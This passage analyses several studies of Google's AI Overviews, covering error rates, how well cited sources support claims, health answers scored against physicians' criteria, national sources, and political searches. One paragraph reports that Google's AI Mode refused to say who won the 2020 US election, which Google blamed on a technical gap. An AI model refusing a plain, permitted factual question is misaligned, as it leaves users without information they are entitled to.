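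5 trillion × 0.50 × 0.09 = 225 billion wrong overviews a year

That is about 616 million a day, or 26 million an hour. TechSpot reports more than 57 million an hour. The same calculation produces that figure if one overview in ten is wrong and every search shows an overview, but not every search does. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. The last row uses a hypothetical error rate of 1%.

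| Share of searches with an overview | Share of overviews that are wrong | Wrong overviews a year | Wrong overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 500 billion | 57 million |
| 50% | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 62 billion | 7 million |
| 50% | 1% | 25 billion | 3 million |

Each row combines numbers from different sets of searches, so none of these totals is a measurement. The 5 trillion figure is for searches worldwide, while the 13.7% is Xu and colleagues' rate for trending American searches. The 50% is Chandler's assumption, although it is close to Grossman and colleagues' rate for everyday searches. The 9% comes from obscure trivia questions.

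Multiplying the numbers would be valid only if overviews were wrong about as often on real searches as on SimpleQA. Google says it withholds overviews when it lacks confidence in them, so the searches that show one may be easier than average. But Oumi graded only the answer to each question, and counting every false statement in an overview could find more errors.

The totals also treat all errors alike. A wrong founding date for a village counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine, and an overview the searcher scrolls past counts as much as one they act on. If a million people run the same search and see the same mistake, that adds a million to the total. The calculation does support the more modest conclusion that, with this many searches, even a very low error rate produces billions of wrong answers a year. The same would be true of errors in the top-ranked result, so a large total doesn't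 show that overviews are worse than what they replaced.

### Checking 98,020 claims against their links

Xu and colleagues collected overviews for trending searches rather than trivia questions. They had no list of right answers for these searches, so they checked whether the overviews' claims were supported, not whether they were correct. They started with 7,583 overviews and excluded 92, mostly because they contained no factual claim to check.

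A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into individual claims, about 13 on average. For example, an overview about the 2026 draft of new players in American football became 13 claims, including the dates, the city and three of the channels showing it. The same model then compared each claim with the full text of every cited page the researchers could collect, and gave the claim one of five labels.

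| Label | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | The start time, the usual length and the previous year's end time | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief*, Dan Levy's first feature film as director, dates from 2024 | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another | 1.4% |
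| Incorrect | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | A statement that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but no mention of AXS | 7.0% |

The researchers counted claims with the first two labels as supported and claims with the other three as unsupported. By that count, 11.0% of claims were unsupported. An "omitted" claim may still be true, and a page that contradicts an "incorrect" claim may itself be wrong.

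Unsupported claims were distributed unevenly, so some overviews were much worse than average and many were better. Every claim had support in 41.9% of overviews. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would have been free of unsupported ones. Fewer than half the claims had support in 2.7% of overviews, and 64 overviews had no supported claims.

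Oumi found 33% of claims unsupported, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. Much of the gap is probably because Oumi checked only linked passages while Xu and colleagues read whole pages, though the searches and AI judges also differed. Yet the share of overviews with full support was similar, at 42% for Xu and colleagues and 39% for Oumi, which also required the answer to be correct. The overviews Oumi tested were short, with about three claims each, so each had fewer chances to include an unsupported claim. Writers can therefore report that 89% of claims are supported or that more than half of overviews are "untrustworthy" without contradicting each other.

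### Weather reports and unread social posts

The 11.0% figure includes some claims that were probably correct. Overviews about the weather take temperatures and wind speeds from live data that Google receives directly. The researchers often collected the linked weather page hours or days later, when its numbers had changed, so the model marked a correct forecast as contradicted or missing. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, were supported. Searches about school closures during storms caused the same problem on a smaller scale. When the researchers excluded such searches from the other categories, between 85.9% and 94.8% of the claims in each were supported.

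Weather has less effect on the total because the climate category contained only 128 of the overviews. If these had the average number of claims, they would account for about 850 of the 10,816 unsupported claims, and excluding the category would lower the overall unsupported rate from 11.0% to about 10.3%.

Leaving out social media could have raised the unsupported share much more. Xu and colleagues did not collect posts or videos from platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which often require a login and block automated visits. A fact taken from a linked YouTube video would count as omitted unless another cited page also contained it. Of the 9,449 claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 were in overviews with at least one social media link. If the uncollected posts and videos supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

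Under the study's own rules, unread posts could lower the total only to about 6.7%, not to the 5.3% that the researchers present as a floor. About 1,400 of the 5,658 claims were labelled incorrect because a page the researchers had read contradicted them. If a YouTube video supported such a claim, the claim would only become ambiguous, which still counts as unsupported.

There is also little evidence that the unread posts caused most of the problem. A typical overview had eight links, and about 14% of all links led to social platforms. If the social links were scattered at random, roughly 70% of overviews would contain at least one, so finding 60% of the apparently unsupported claims in such overviews is no more than chance would produce. This comparison is rough because the links may cluster in certain overviews. A better test would compare support in overviews with and without social links.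 Some mislabelled weather forecasts remain in the 5.3%, however, which lowers the estimate. The true share is probably between 5% and 11%, and more likely in the upper half of that range.

### How people checked the AI checker

Two human annotators, one of them the study's first author, tested both steps of the automated process. For 100 overviews, they compared the text with the claims the model had extracted. Of the 1,379 claims, 24 were faulty, usually because they made no sense out of context, and none was invented. But the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six of those in the text. The 11.0% figure would be too low if the missed facts were less well supported than the others, but the study gives no reason to think they were.

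The annotators then relabelled 100 claims, 20 from each category, and their labels matched the model's on 98. They matched on all 60 claims labelled ambiguous, incorrect or omitted. Both mistakes were in the supported categories, where the model had rated the support too highly. When Xu and colleagues weighted the results by how common each label is, the model's accuracy was 95.6%.

Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the claims labelled clear, because they make up 84.6% of the total. One mistake in a sample of 20 gives an error rate of 5%, but the sample is far too small to establish that rate. At 5%, more than 4,000 clear claims would be mislabelled. If those claims actually had no support, the unsupported share would rise to about 15%. Some of them may only have deserved the label "vague", which would not change the unsupported share. The annotators also worked from the pages the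 model had selected as relevant, so they might have missed support on other pages.

### What a fair comparison with ranked results would need

None of these tests compared overviews with the ranked results for the same questions. The Decoder criticises the Oumi study for this, noting that ordinary web pages contain mistakes too. Researchers can't simply run Oumi's test on a ranked list, because a list of ten links does not give one answer to mark right or wrong. If four pages give a lake's depth as 122 metres, one gives 212 and the other five don't mention it, the answer a searcher finds depends on which pages they open.

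Researchers could mark the page at the top of the list instead. But that page may not contain the answer at all, and a searcher who finds no answer is in a different position from one who finds a wrong answer. Suppose, with invented figures for the page, that 100 people each ask a different question:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overview | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| First ranked page | 80 | 5 | 15 |

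The overview here gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Wei and colleagues suggest a scoring method in which a right answer earns one point, no answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *p* points. The overview scores 91 − 9*p* and the page 80 − 5*p*, so the two are equal when *p* is 2.75. The overview is better if a mistake does less harm than that, as it might in a pub quiz. The page is better for more harmful mistakes, as might occur with a drug dose, provided that the 15 people without an answer keep looking.

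Testing whether cited sources support a claim has no real equivalent for ranked results. Google normally takes the short extract under each link from the page itself, so the page almost always contains those words. An extract can mislead by leaving out context, but it can't add a fact that the page lacks. Every unsupported claim in an overview is therefore an error that the ranked list would not have had.

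The closest human baseline is the additional annotator in the SimpleQA check, who scored 94.4% on 1,000 questions, compared with 91% for overviews in February. Excluding faulty questions and grading mistakes, the annotator made 13 errors, or about 1.3%. With the adjustment above, the error rate for overviews is between 4% and 5%. This suggests that a careful person with web access was still more accurate than an overview on such questions, but the comparison makes people look more accurate than they usually are. The annotator was doing a job and had no reason to stop at the first result. The set also excluded questions on which the first two annotators disagreed, which would have removed many that people get wrong.

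A fair test would start with a random sample of real searches, including those that show no overview, and have experts settle the right answers in advance. Researchers would then randomly assign people to a results page with or without the overview, let them search as usual, and record what they believed at the end, how sure they were and how long they took. Only Google could draw such a sample from its own records. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that companies operating AI at this scale should pay for independent audits, and that Google had published no comprehensive, independently verified figures.

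## Audits of health answers

Health is the subject on which researchers have measured source credibility, citation support and accuracy for the same set of overviews. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026. Overviews cited pages that were slightly less transparent than the top-ranked results, and their links supported little more than half of the statements they accompanied. On questions for which physicians had identified a harmful or inaccurate claim in advance, 22% of overviews made that claim. Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest.

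### Questions with physicians' marking schemes

The questions came from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test language models on realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation. Each criterion awards up to 10 points for something a good answer should include or deducts up to 10 for something it should avoid. One awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned, so an accurate answer can score badly if it leaves things out.

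Agnoli and colleagues kept the English questions that a medical professional could answer and dropped administrative tasks, such as writing up a patient's notes. They submitted each question word for word as a search from the United States. The typical question was 31 words long, and about four in ten combined several chat messages, so these were not typical Google searches. The main conclusions held when the researchers repeated the main analyses on 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer.

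Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions. Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026), in *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google's AI overviews*, found one for 87.7% of 900 American health queries. The rate was 26.6% for the health queries among Xu and colleagues' trending searches. Differences in how the searches were worded probably explain much of this range. Google clearly does not consider the whole subject of health too sensitive for overviews.

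About 9% of the overviews had no source. The rate was 17.6% for questions the researchers classed as high risk, such as possible emergencies, and 6.4% for low-risk ones. Among the short questions, the gap was much smaller, at 7.5% versus 4.3%. The researchers removed all video links because a video page has no text to check, so an overview that linked only to videos may have been counted as having no source.

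### Which health pages overviews cite

Overviews cited 44.4% of the first five ranked results. Grossman and colleagues found an 18% overlap for searches in general, but they measured overlap as a share of all the pages in either list. On that measure, the overlap in the health study is 20% (6,412 shared pages out of 31,688).

The two lists also favoured different publishers, though the National Institutes of Health led both.

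| Website | Share of overview citations | Share of top five ranked results |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (US) | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Mayo Clinic | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Centers for Disease Control (US) | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| National Health Service (UK) | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| WebMD | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Healthline | 1.8% | 1.3% |

Agnoli and colleagues read this as a shift from hospitals and governments towards commercial health publishers. The shift is real, but it is partly due to the different lengths of the lists. Overviews cited more pages than the five ranked results they were compared with, so a site could have a smaller share of the overview links even if it appeared equally often in both. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, appeared 1,119 times in overviews and 1,158 times in the ranked results.

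The researchers wrote software to rate the pages on six yes-or-no criteria from two established checklists for health websites. Ranked results scored higher than pages in overviews on four criteria. On average, 64% of ranked pages and 59% of pages in overviews had an identifiable medical author or reviewer, or came from a public or academic institution. The gaps were smaller for disclosing interests (35% and 32%), giving dates (65% and 63%) and citing references (49% and 48%), and the gap in citing references disappeared for short questions. The criteria measure a page's transparency and don't test whether its advice is correct.

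Even this small advantage for the ranked results is uncertain, because the researchers could not collect Reddit and Quora threads, which Huang and colleagues had found far more often in ranked results than in overviews. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) included such sites in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, a study of 1,508 American searches about pregnancy and baby care, and found the opposite. (This is a different Hu from the one who tested models on changing facts.) Among the 144 most common websites, those of low credibility, mainly social media and shops, supplied 17% of the links in overviews and 35% of the ranked links. As with trending searches, overviews look better than the full list of ranked results but no better than the top results.

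### How often the links supported the answer

Agnoli and colleagues treated each paragraph or bullet point in an overview as one statement. They sorted the 24,060 statements into five groups.

| Kind of statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Linked to a page that supported it | 23.8% |
| Linked only to pages that did not support it | 26.8% |
| Linked, but the researchers could not read every page and found no support on the rest | 10.9% |
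| Factual, with no link | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 17.8% |

The support rate covers only the first two rows, in which 5,735 of 12,175 statements (47.1%) had support. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the linked pages gave that instruction.

HallOumi, a free model from Oumi, the start-up behind the trivia test, made these judgements. It was stricter than people. Human coders examined 100 of the statements and found support for 67, of which HallOumi recognised 51, or 76.1% (its sensitivity). Of the 33 that the coders found unsupported, HallOumi agreed on 30, or 90.9% (its specificity). A standard formula uses these two rates to estimate what the coders would have found across the whole sample:

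(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The corrected rate is therefore 56.7%. The plausible range is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction depends on only 100 statements. The rate excludes factual statements that had no link. If those count as failures, links supported about 40% of all factual statements.

### What the physicians' criteria found

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the overviews against 41,180 criteria. Not every question had every kind of criterion, so each result covers a different number of overviews.

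| Measure | Overviews assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned for accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% |
| Points earned for completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% |
| Contained a harmful or inaccurate claim that physicians had named | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Met a general criterion of "no factually incorrect information" | 861 | 93.4% |
| Advised care with the right urgency when the question concerned emergency referral | 413 | 94.9% |

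Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for omitting correct information and 11% were for errors, so the 54.2% accuracy score does not mean that nearly half of what they stated was false. The low score for completeness has a similar cause. HealthBench's physicians wrote their criteria for chatbots, which tend to give longer answers than an overview's average of 283 words, and longer overviews scored slightly better.

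The grader found no factual errors in 93.4% of overviews on the general criterion, but found a harmful or inaccurate claim in 22.2% on the specific criteria. The two figures come from different sets of questions, and the second set consists of questions on which physicians expected a particular mistake. The general criterion also required the grader to notice an error without any hint of what it might be, while the specific criteria described the error to look for, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The general check missed many such claims, which appeared in 28% of the overviews that passed it. Some of these claims may be dangerous advice rather than false statements, and a check for factual errors could reasonably let those through.

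The 22.2% is thus the more informative figure, but it does not apply to all health searches. It amounts to about 458 overviews, or 13% of everything the researchers graded. The rate was 35.4% for questions where the level of detail mattered most and 27.5% where the medical evidence was uncertain. It was lowest, at 13.0%, for emergency referrals, where the right advice was simply to get help. About 21 of the 413 answers on emergency referral still got the urgency wrong.

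The grader's reliability is also uncertain. In a check on 3,000 chatbot answers, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another. But that check covered only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, which apply to many questions. The harmful claims came from criteria each written for a single question, and the study reports no comparison with physicians on those.

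The study gives good reason to distrust overviews on difficult medical questions, but it can't show that searchers got better advice before overviews existed, because nobody applied the criteria to the ranked results. A single Mayo Clinic page might also score poorly for completeness on a detailed question about one patient, and a searcher might read three pages or stop after one.

### Why better support did not mean better answers

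After a Guardian investigation, Google said its clinicians had found that many of the disputed answers were not inaccurate and were also supported by high-quality websites, according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. In the Northwestern data, though, an overview's support rate had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score for accuracy and completeness. The 320 overviews without sources scored 40.4% on average, compared with 39.2% for those with sources.

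Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- The cited pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus, so an overview can repeat them faithfully and still be wrong.
- Gemini may write mainly from what it learned in training, in which case the retrieved pages contribute little to the answer.
- Google may find the links after the model has written the answer, so they do not show what the model used.

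The first explanation is the least convincing because the National Institutes of Health and the Cleveland Clinic head the source list, although a good page can still be wrong for a particular patient. The second is consistent with the finding that overviews without sources did as well as the others. Web search greatly improved Gemini's answers about changing facts in tests by Hu, Singh and colleagues, but much medical advice changes slowly, and the model may be able to give it without searching. The third is consistent with Google's guide for website owners. However, if Google looked for pages to match each finished sentence and did it well, most links would support their sentences, and here little more than half did. Separating the explanations would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval, which the study did not do.

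The measures may also have hidden a relationship between support and scores. Support concerns what an overview contains, while most of the lost points were for what it omitted. Each overview had only about four statements that the researchers could check, and HallOumi disagreed with people on 19 of 100 statements. Random errors like these pull a correlation towards zero. Among the short questions, the correlation was 0.06, which is tiny but probably not due to chance. A sharper test would check whether the claims that physicians had named as harmful were supported by links less often than the rest of the answer.

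If the finding holds, readers can follow the links to check whether a claim has a source, but better links alone would not help them much in judging whether the whole answer is good advice.

### Why the support rate is so far below 89%

Xu and colleagues found support for 89.0% of claims in overviews on trending searches, and the rate was highest for health, at 94.8%. The topic of health therefore can't explain the much lower rate in the Northwestern study, whose team asked different questions and counted different things.

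| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending searches, including 74 health overviews | 3,611 detailed health questions |
| Unit | A single fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages checked | Every readable page the overview cited | Only the pages linked to that statement |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, whose few known errors were too generous | HallOumi, which was too strict |
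| Supported on health | 94.8% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

Agnoli and colleagues attribute part of the gap to harder questions, but their results suggest that difficulty plays a fairly small part. Support fell only from 52.2% on the questions with the fewest criteria to 46.3% on those with the most, and it was just 49.9% on the short questions. Trending health searches may be easier than any of these, but the study has no such questions for comparison.

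The checker accounts for about ten percentage points, the difference between 47.1% and 56.7%.

The unit of assessment probably matters more. HallOumi checked whole sentences and counted a paragraph as supported if at least half of its factual sentences passed. A sentence about a medicine might give its use, its dose, a side effect and an age limit. If each fact had an 89% chance of support, independently of the others, all four would be supported only 63% of the time (0.89⁴). At the 94.8% rate for health, this would be 81%, so sentence length alone can't explain the whole gap either.

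The two studies also differed in which pages could support a fact. An overview in either study typically cited about eight pages. If a fact appeared on the third page but Google linked it to the fifth, Xu and colleagues would count it as supported and Agnoli and colleagues would not. HallOumi also checked sentences against short, overlapping sections of each page, so a sentence that combined facts from the top and bottom of a long article could fail. Google changed its models between the two studies, and nobody has measured how that affected support.

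The high rate therefore estimates how often a fact appears somewhere among an overview's sources. The low rate is closer to how often a reader who clicks the link beside a sentence would find that sentence's content on the page. Oumi's 67%, for single claims checked against linked passages, lies between them.

### Overviews and snippets on pregnancy and babies

The pregnancy study by Hu and colleagues compared overviews with featured snippets. The researchers took real questions from a public collection of Bing searches, added reworded versions of some, and ran them on Google in April 2025 from a New York address. Overviews appeared for 84% of the searches and snippets for 32.5%. Both appeared on 322 results pages, and human coders found that the two answers were inconsistent on about a third of these pages.

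| Kind of disagreement | Share of the 322 pages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 1.8% | Feta in pregnancy: possibly unsafe in the overview, on a list of safe foods in the snippet |
| Different numbers | 18.7% | Baby acne: gone in weeks or months in the overview, in days to a couple of weeks in the snippet |
| Other mismatch | 11.8% | Ice cream in pregnancy: only if pasteurised and free of raw egg in the overview, like any sugary treat in the snippet |

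This is not an error rate, because the coders did not decide which answer was right. Only about six pairs contradicted each other outright, and some of the mismatched numbers hardly conflict. For example, one overview said babies can start cereal at six months, while the snippet said a child can eat various foods, including cereal, by seven or eight months.

The overview was sometimes better than the snippet. The snippet about feta was the more dangerous answer to follow, because feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. A search for how to bring up a newborn baby produced a snippet about how to lift one. But when asked which side to sleep on in pregnancy, both answers recommended the left, and only the snippet mentioned that other positions are associated with a higher risk of stillbirth. Overall, the coders rated 96.6% of overviews and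 88.7% of snippets as highly relevant to the question.

Disagreement rose to 40.7% when the coders compared only the words Google highlighted in each answer, so a parent who skims the page is more likely to get conflicting advice than one who reads both answers in full.

Only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets told people to consult a health professional, even as an option. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported that the company was playing down its warnings, and quoted its promise that overviews "will inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". The 11% is weak evidence that Google broke that promise, because nobody has established which of these searches needed a warning. A parent asking how long baby acne lasts may not need one. When questions were reworded to ask whether something was safe or unsafe, more overviews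 (13% to 21%) explicitly advised seeing a professional. The 94.9% figure for emergency referrals in the Northwestern study also suggests that overviews usually send people for help when the need is obvious.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether leading questions produce answers that lean the same way, which Google warns can happen with questions about iguanas. They asked each of 118 questions in three ways, such as whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them and whether it is unsafe. The tone of the overviews did not clearly follow the tone of the question. There was a slight tendency to do so, which could be due to chance, but a larger test might still find an effect.

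The researchers found 157 overviews in the code of the results pages that Google had generated but hidden from the searcher, rare evidence of how it withholds them. About 16% of these had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones. Where a snippet also appeared, 31% of the hidden overviews agreed with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Many of the hidden overviews contained material against abortion or vaccination. At least on these subjects, the answers Google's filter removed were worse than those it let through. Studies that examine only visible overviews therefore measure the combined effect of the model and the filter.

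### YouTube and national health sources

In *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) compared health sources across 12 countries. In May 2026 they ran 120 popular searches on subjects such as diabetes, abortion and acupuncture, using Google in 11 countries and Baidu in China. In the United States, Google's overviews cited YouTube more often than any other website, including those of the Mayo Clinic, the Centers for Disease Control and the World Health Organization. YouTube was also the most cited website in many of the other countries.

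Two other studies also found that AI Overviews often cite YouTube for health searches. In Sünkler and colleagues' study of American searches, YouTube was the second most cited source. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026), a study for the marketing company SE Ranking, analysed 50,807 German health searches. YouTube received 4.43% of the overviews' citations, more than any other source, but was only eleventh in the ranked results. That comparison left out Google's separate video boxes, so it exaggerates the difference.

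Google responded, according to The Guardian (2026), that many credible health authorities and licensed professionals publish on YouTube, and that results from Germany could not be extrapolated to other regions. The two later studies have largely answered the second point. The first has some support. Six of the eleven YouTube channels that Zha and Chang list as the most cited belong to hospitals or health networks, led by Mass General Brigham, and those six received two-thirds of the citations on the list. The list also includes The Infographics Show, a general entertainment channel. In the German data, 24 of the 25 most cited videos came from medical channels, but those 25 made up less than 1% of the links to YouTube.

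Counting the channels that overviews cite doesn't show whether a video contains what the overview claims. Neither of the main tests of whether cited sources support the overviews' claims covers YouTube, the website that health overviews cite most. Agnoli and colleagues removed video links, and Xu and colleagues did not collect videos.

Zha and Chang also measured how often overviews cited sources from the searcher's own country. For searches in English, the share was 48.2% in Australia, 41.3% in the United Kingdom and 33.7% in the United States, but only 8.5% in Norway, 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. They identified most local sources by the ending of the web address, such as .ng for Nigeria. A Nigerian hospital with a .com address would count as foreign, so the lowest figures are probably underestimates.

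The language of the search made a large difference. The same searches returned many more local sources when the researchers translated them.

| Country | Local sources, searching in English | Local sources, searching in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |

The study says its non-English searches used each country's main native language, but the only languages besides English were Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the Malaysian searches were apparently in Chinese, not Malay. Zha and Chang did not collect ranked results, so the same pattern may well exist in ordinary search.

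Foreign sources can be a problem when the right answer depends on the country, as with vaccination schedules, available medicines and abortion law. Overviews scored lowest on the group of HealthBench questions that call for advice suited to local conditions, earning 19.5% of the points for accuracy and completeness. Agnoli and colleagues ran every search in English from the United States, so only the text of the question indicated where the patient lived.

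## Political and disputed questions

Political bias can enter AI Overviews in three ways. Google may show them on some subjects but not others, the cited sources may favour one side, or the text itself may favour one side. Each can occur without the others. Before a Swiss referendum in June 2026, overviews cited more pages against the proposal than for it, yet one analysis found that the answers favoured its supporters.

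### When overviews appear on politics

In published studies, AI Overviews appeared on between 7.5% and 93.8% of political searches. The lowest rate is from Xu and colleagues, who found overviews on 162 of 2,166 trending political searches in the United States. The highest is from Grossman and colleagues, who searched for "What is the politician [NAME] known for?" with the name of every member of the US Congress and of the runners-up in the last election.

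Both figures can be right because the searches differ in wording and timing. Most trending searches are just a few keywords, while Grossman and colleagues used a full question. Across all subjects in Xu and colleagues' data, overviews appeared for 3.4% of two-word searches and 58.1% of searches with six or more words. Someone who types only a senator's name is therefore probably much less likely to see an overview than someone who asks what the senator is known for.

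A politician's past record is also more settled than the day's news. Grossman and colleagues found overviews on 4.8% of searches that had started trending within the previous five days, compared with 12.7% of older ones. Their 93.8% figure comes from searches that all used one sentence with the name changed, so it is weak evidence about other political searches.

Xu and colleagues see the low rate of AI Overviews for political searches, 7.5%, as consistent with Google's stated caution on sensitive topics. Wording alone can't explain it, because even searches that weren't questions averaged 9.5%. But the rate was also low for climate (7.4%), which consisted largely of weather searches, and for sport (9.8%), so Google may be avoiding fast-moving news as much as politics.

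Studies in other countries found rates between these extremes. Weinbrand, a doctoral researcher in Australia, examined more than 17,000 results pages from April to June 2025, covering political issues, elections, politicians and political news. Nearly half had an overview, according to ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026). Searches about long-running issues tended to produce fuller answers than searches about political news, but these answers often lacked prominent links beside the text.

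According to Renascence, AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated systems, ran 4,480 election-related searches and found that Google did not reliably withhold overviews. The audit preceded three German state elections in September 2026. Reuter (2026), in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*, compares the results to roulette because it was hard to see why Google showed an overview for one search and not another.

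In Australia, Google sometimes displayed a notice that no overview was available, most often for political figures and sensitive topics. Google didn't specify in the notice whether the cause was a lack of reliable information, a technical problem or a deliberate choice. Withholding overviews could itself favour one side if Google did it more often for one party's candidates. Neither of the two American studies reports rates by party.

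A filter can also block a plain fact. In October 2026, a week before the US midterm elections, AI Mode refused to tell American users who had won the 2020 presidential election. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reports that journalists got the right answer, Joe Biden, when they connected through other countries. Google blamed a technical gap. A rule meant for the current election may have blocked a question about an old one, but outsiders can't check. *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that Google showed live results and news links instead of AI Overviews on election day.

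### Covid searches in 2024 and 2025

Covid searches show the sharpest recorded change in how often overviews appear. Aral and colleagues found overviews on 1% of these searches in 2024 and 66% in 2025. They used only 74 Covid queries in each of the seven countries that had overviews in 2024, so that year's 1% is about five searches. A few more overviews in 2024 would have greatly reduced the study's headline increase of 5,600%, but the rise of 65 percentage points is far too large to be chance.

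Only half of the Covid answers had links, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects. Readers of the Covid answers without links could not tell whether the advice came from a health agency or a social media post, or how old it was. Aral and colleagues do not establish why so many Covid answers lacked links.

Aral and colleagues attribute the rise in Covid overviews to American politics. Under President Biden, the White House pressed online platforms to limit Covid misinformation. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump signed an order condemning and ending that policy. They write that exposure to AI answers about Covid then jumped "almost overnight".

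Their data can't show that. The first round of searches ended on 8 November 2024 and the second began on 28 August 2025. Google could have made the change at any point in between, including before Trump took office, and could have made it gradually. The order also concerned the conduct of the federal government and did not require Google to show AI answers.

Overviews became more common on every subject over the same period. In the seven original countries, the rate rose from 51% to about 72% for other health searches and from 5% to about 16% for shopping. The rate for Covid searches rose much more steeply, to nearly the rate for other health searches, so Google probably did lift a restriction specific to Covid. It may have done so because of the new administration, because it trusted its newer models more, or because it decided that Covid no longer needed special treatment five years after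 the pandemic began. Weekly searches from the period, on Covid and on other sensitive health topics, could have helped show which explanation is right.

### What the leaning of sources can show

Aral and colleagues also found that overviews cited significantly fewer left-leaning sites than the ranked results did, and more centrist and right-leaning ones. They again used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores outlets from −10 for the extreme left to +10 for the extreme right. An outlet's positions on economic policy and on social values each count for 35% of its score, and the balance of its news reporting and the bias of its editorials each count for 15%.

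The result describes searches in general, not political ones. Most of the queries were everyday questions, and only about a fifth of the sites had a rating. Aral and colleagues also put sites rated "pro-science" in the centre group, so citing a science site in place of a left-leaning newspaper would count as a move to the centre.

The share of right-leaning sources can rise even if overviews add none. Suppose the ranked results contain five left-leaning sites, three centrist and two right-leaning. If an overview cites all of these except two left-leaning sites, the right-leaning share rises from 20% to 25% and the centrist share from 30% to 37.5%.

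Publishers may have caused some of the rightward shift by blocking Google-Extended. Grossman and colleagues found that overviews less often cited sites that block it, which include the New York Times, CNN and NPR, outlets that American raters usually place left of centre. On questions about politicians, however, overviews cited the New York Times, Politico and the Associated Press more often than the ranked results did, so the shift may not hold for politics, where it would matter most.

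Even firm evidence of a shift to the right would not establish right-wing bias in overviews. An earlier audit found that Google's ranked results favoured centrist and left-leaning sources, so such a shift might make the selection of sources more or less balanced. Political ratings also apply to whole outlets rather than individual claims. A left-leaning newspaper's report of a vote count is not a left-wing claim, and an overview may take a fact from an opinion article without repeating its opinion.

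AI Overviews and ranked results differed little in source reliability on searches about politicians. Sites of medium or low credibility made up 11.4% of rated sources in overviews and 10.6% in the ranked results. Nearly all of these had medium credibility, and only 0.5% of the sources in overviews and 0.2% of those in the ranked results had the lowest rating. About half of all the sources had no rating, and including them could easily reverse so small a gap. The share of medium- or low-credibility sources was somewhat higher for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, at 15.0%.

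### Sources and answers in a Swiss referendum

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reading the cited pages. Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* describes how the watchdog AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich did this before the 14 June 2026 vote on limiting Switzerland's population to 10 million. Voters rejected the proposal by 55% to 45%.

The team ran 456 queries in German, French, Italian, Romansh and English, twice a day from Zurich and Bern, for about nine weeks. Supporters called the proposal the "sustainability initiative" and opponents called it the "chaos initiative", so the queries included both names, as well as endings such as "arguments", "pro", "con" and "how to vote?". In the team's main analysis, 43% of Google queries returned an overview, according to Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy*.

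The searches, which also covered Bing, produced about 940,000 citations. Seven people read 638 of the most-cited pages, which accounted for roughly 82% of the citations, and recorded whether each page supported the proposal, opposed it or gave an overview. A second person independently coded 178 of the pages and disagreed with the first about the topic or position of 47, so even careful readers often classify the same page differently.

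About a third of the sources were balanced, and more of the others opposed the proposal than supported it. This could reflect what people had published. The published results don't compare the cited pages with the pages ranked by ordinary search, so they don't show whether overviews favoured critical pages more than ordinary search did.

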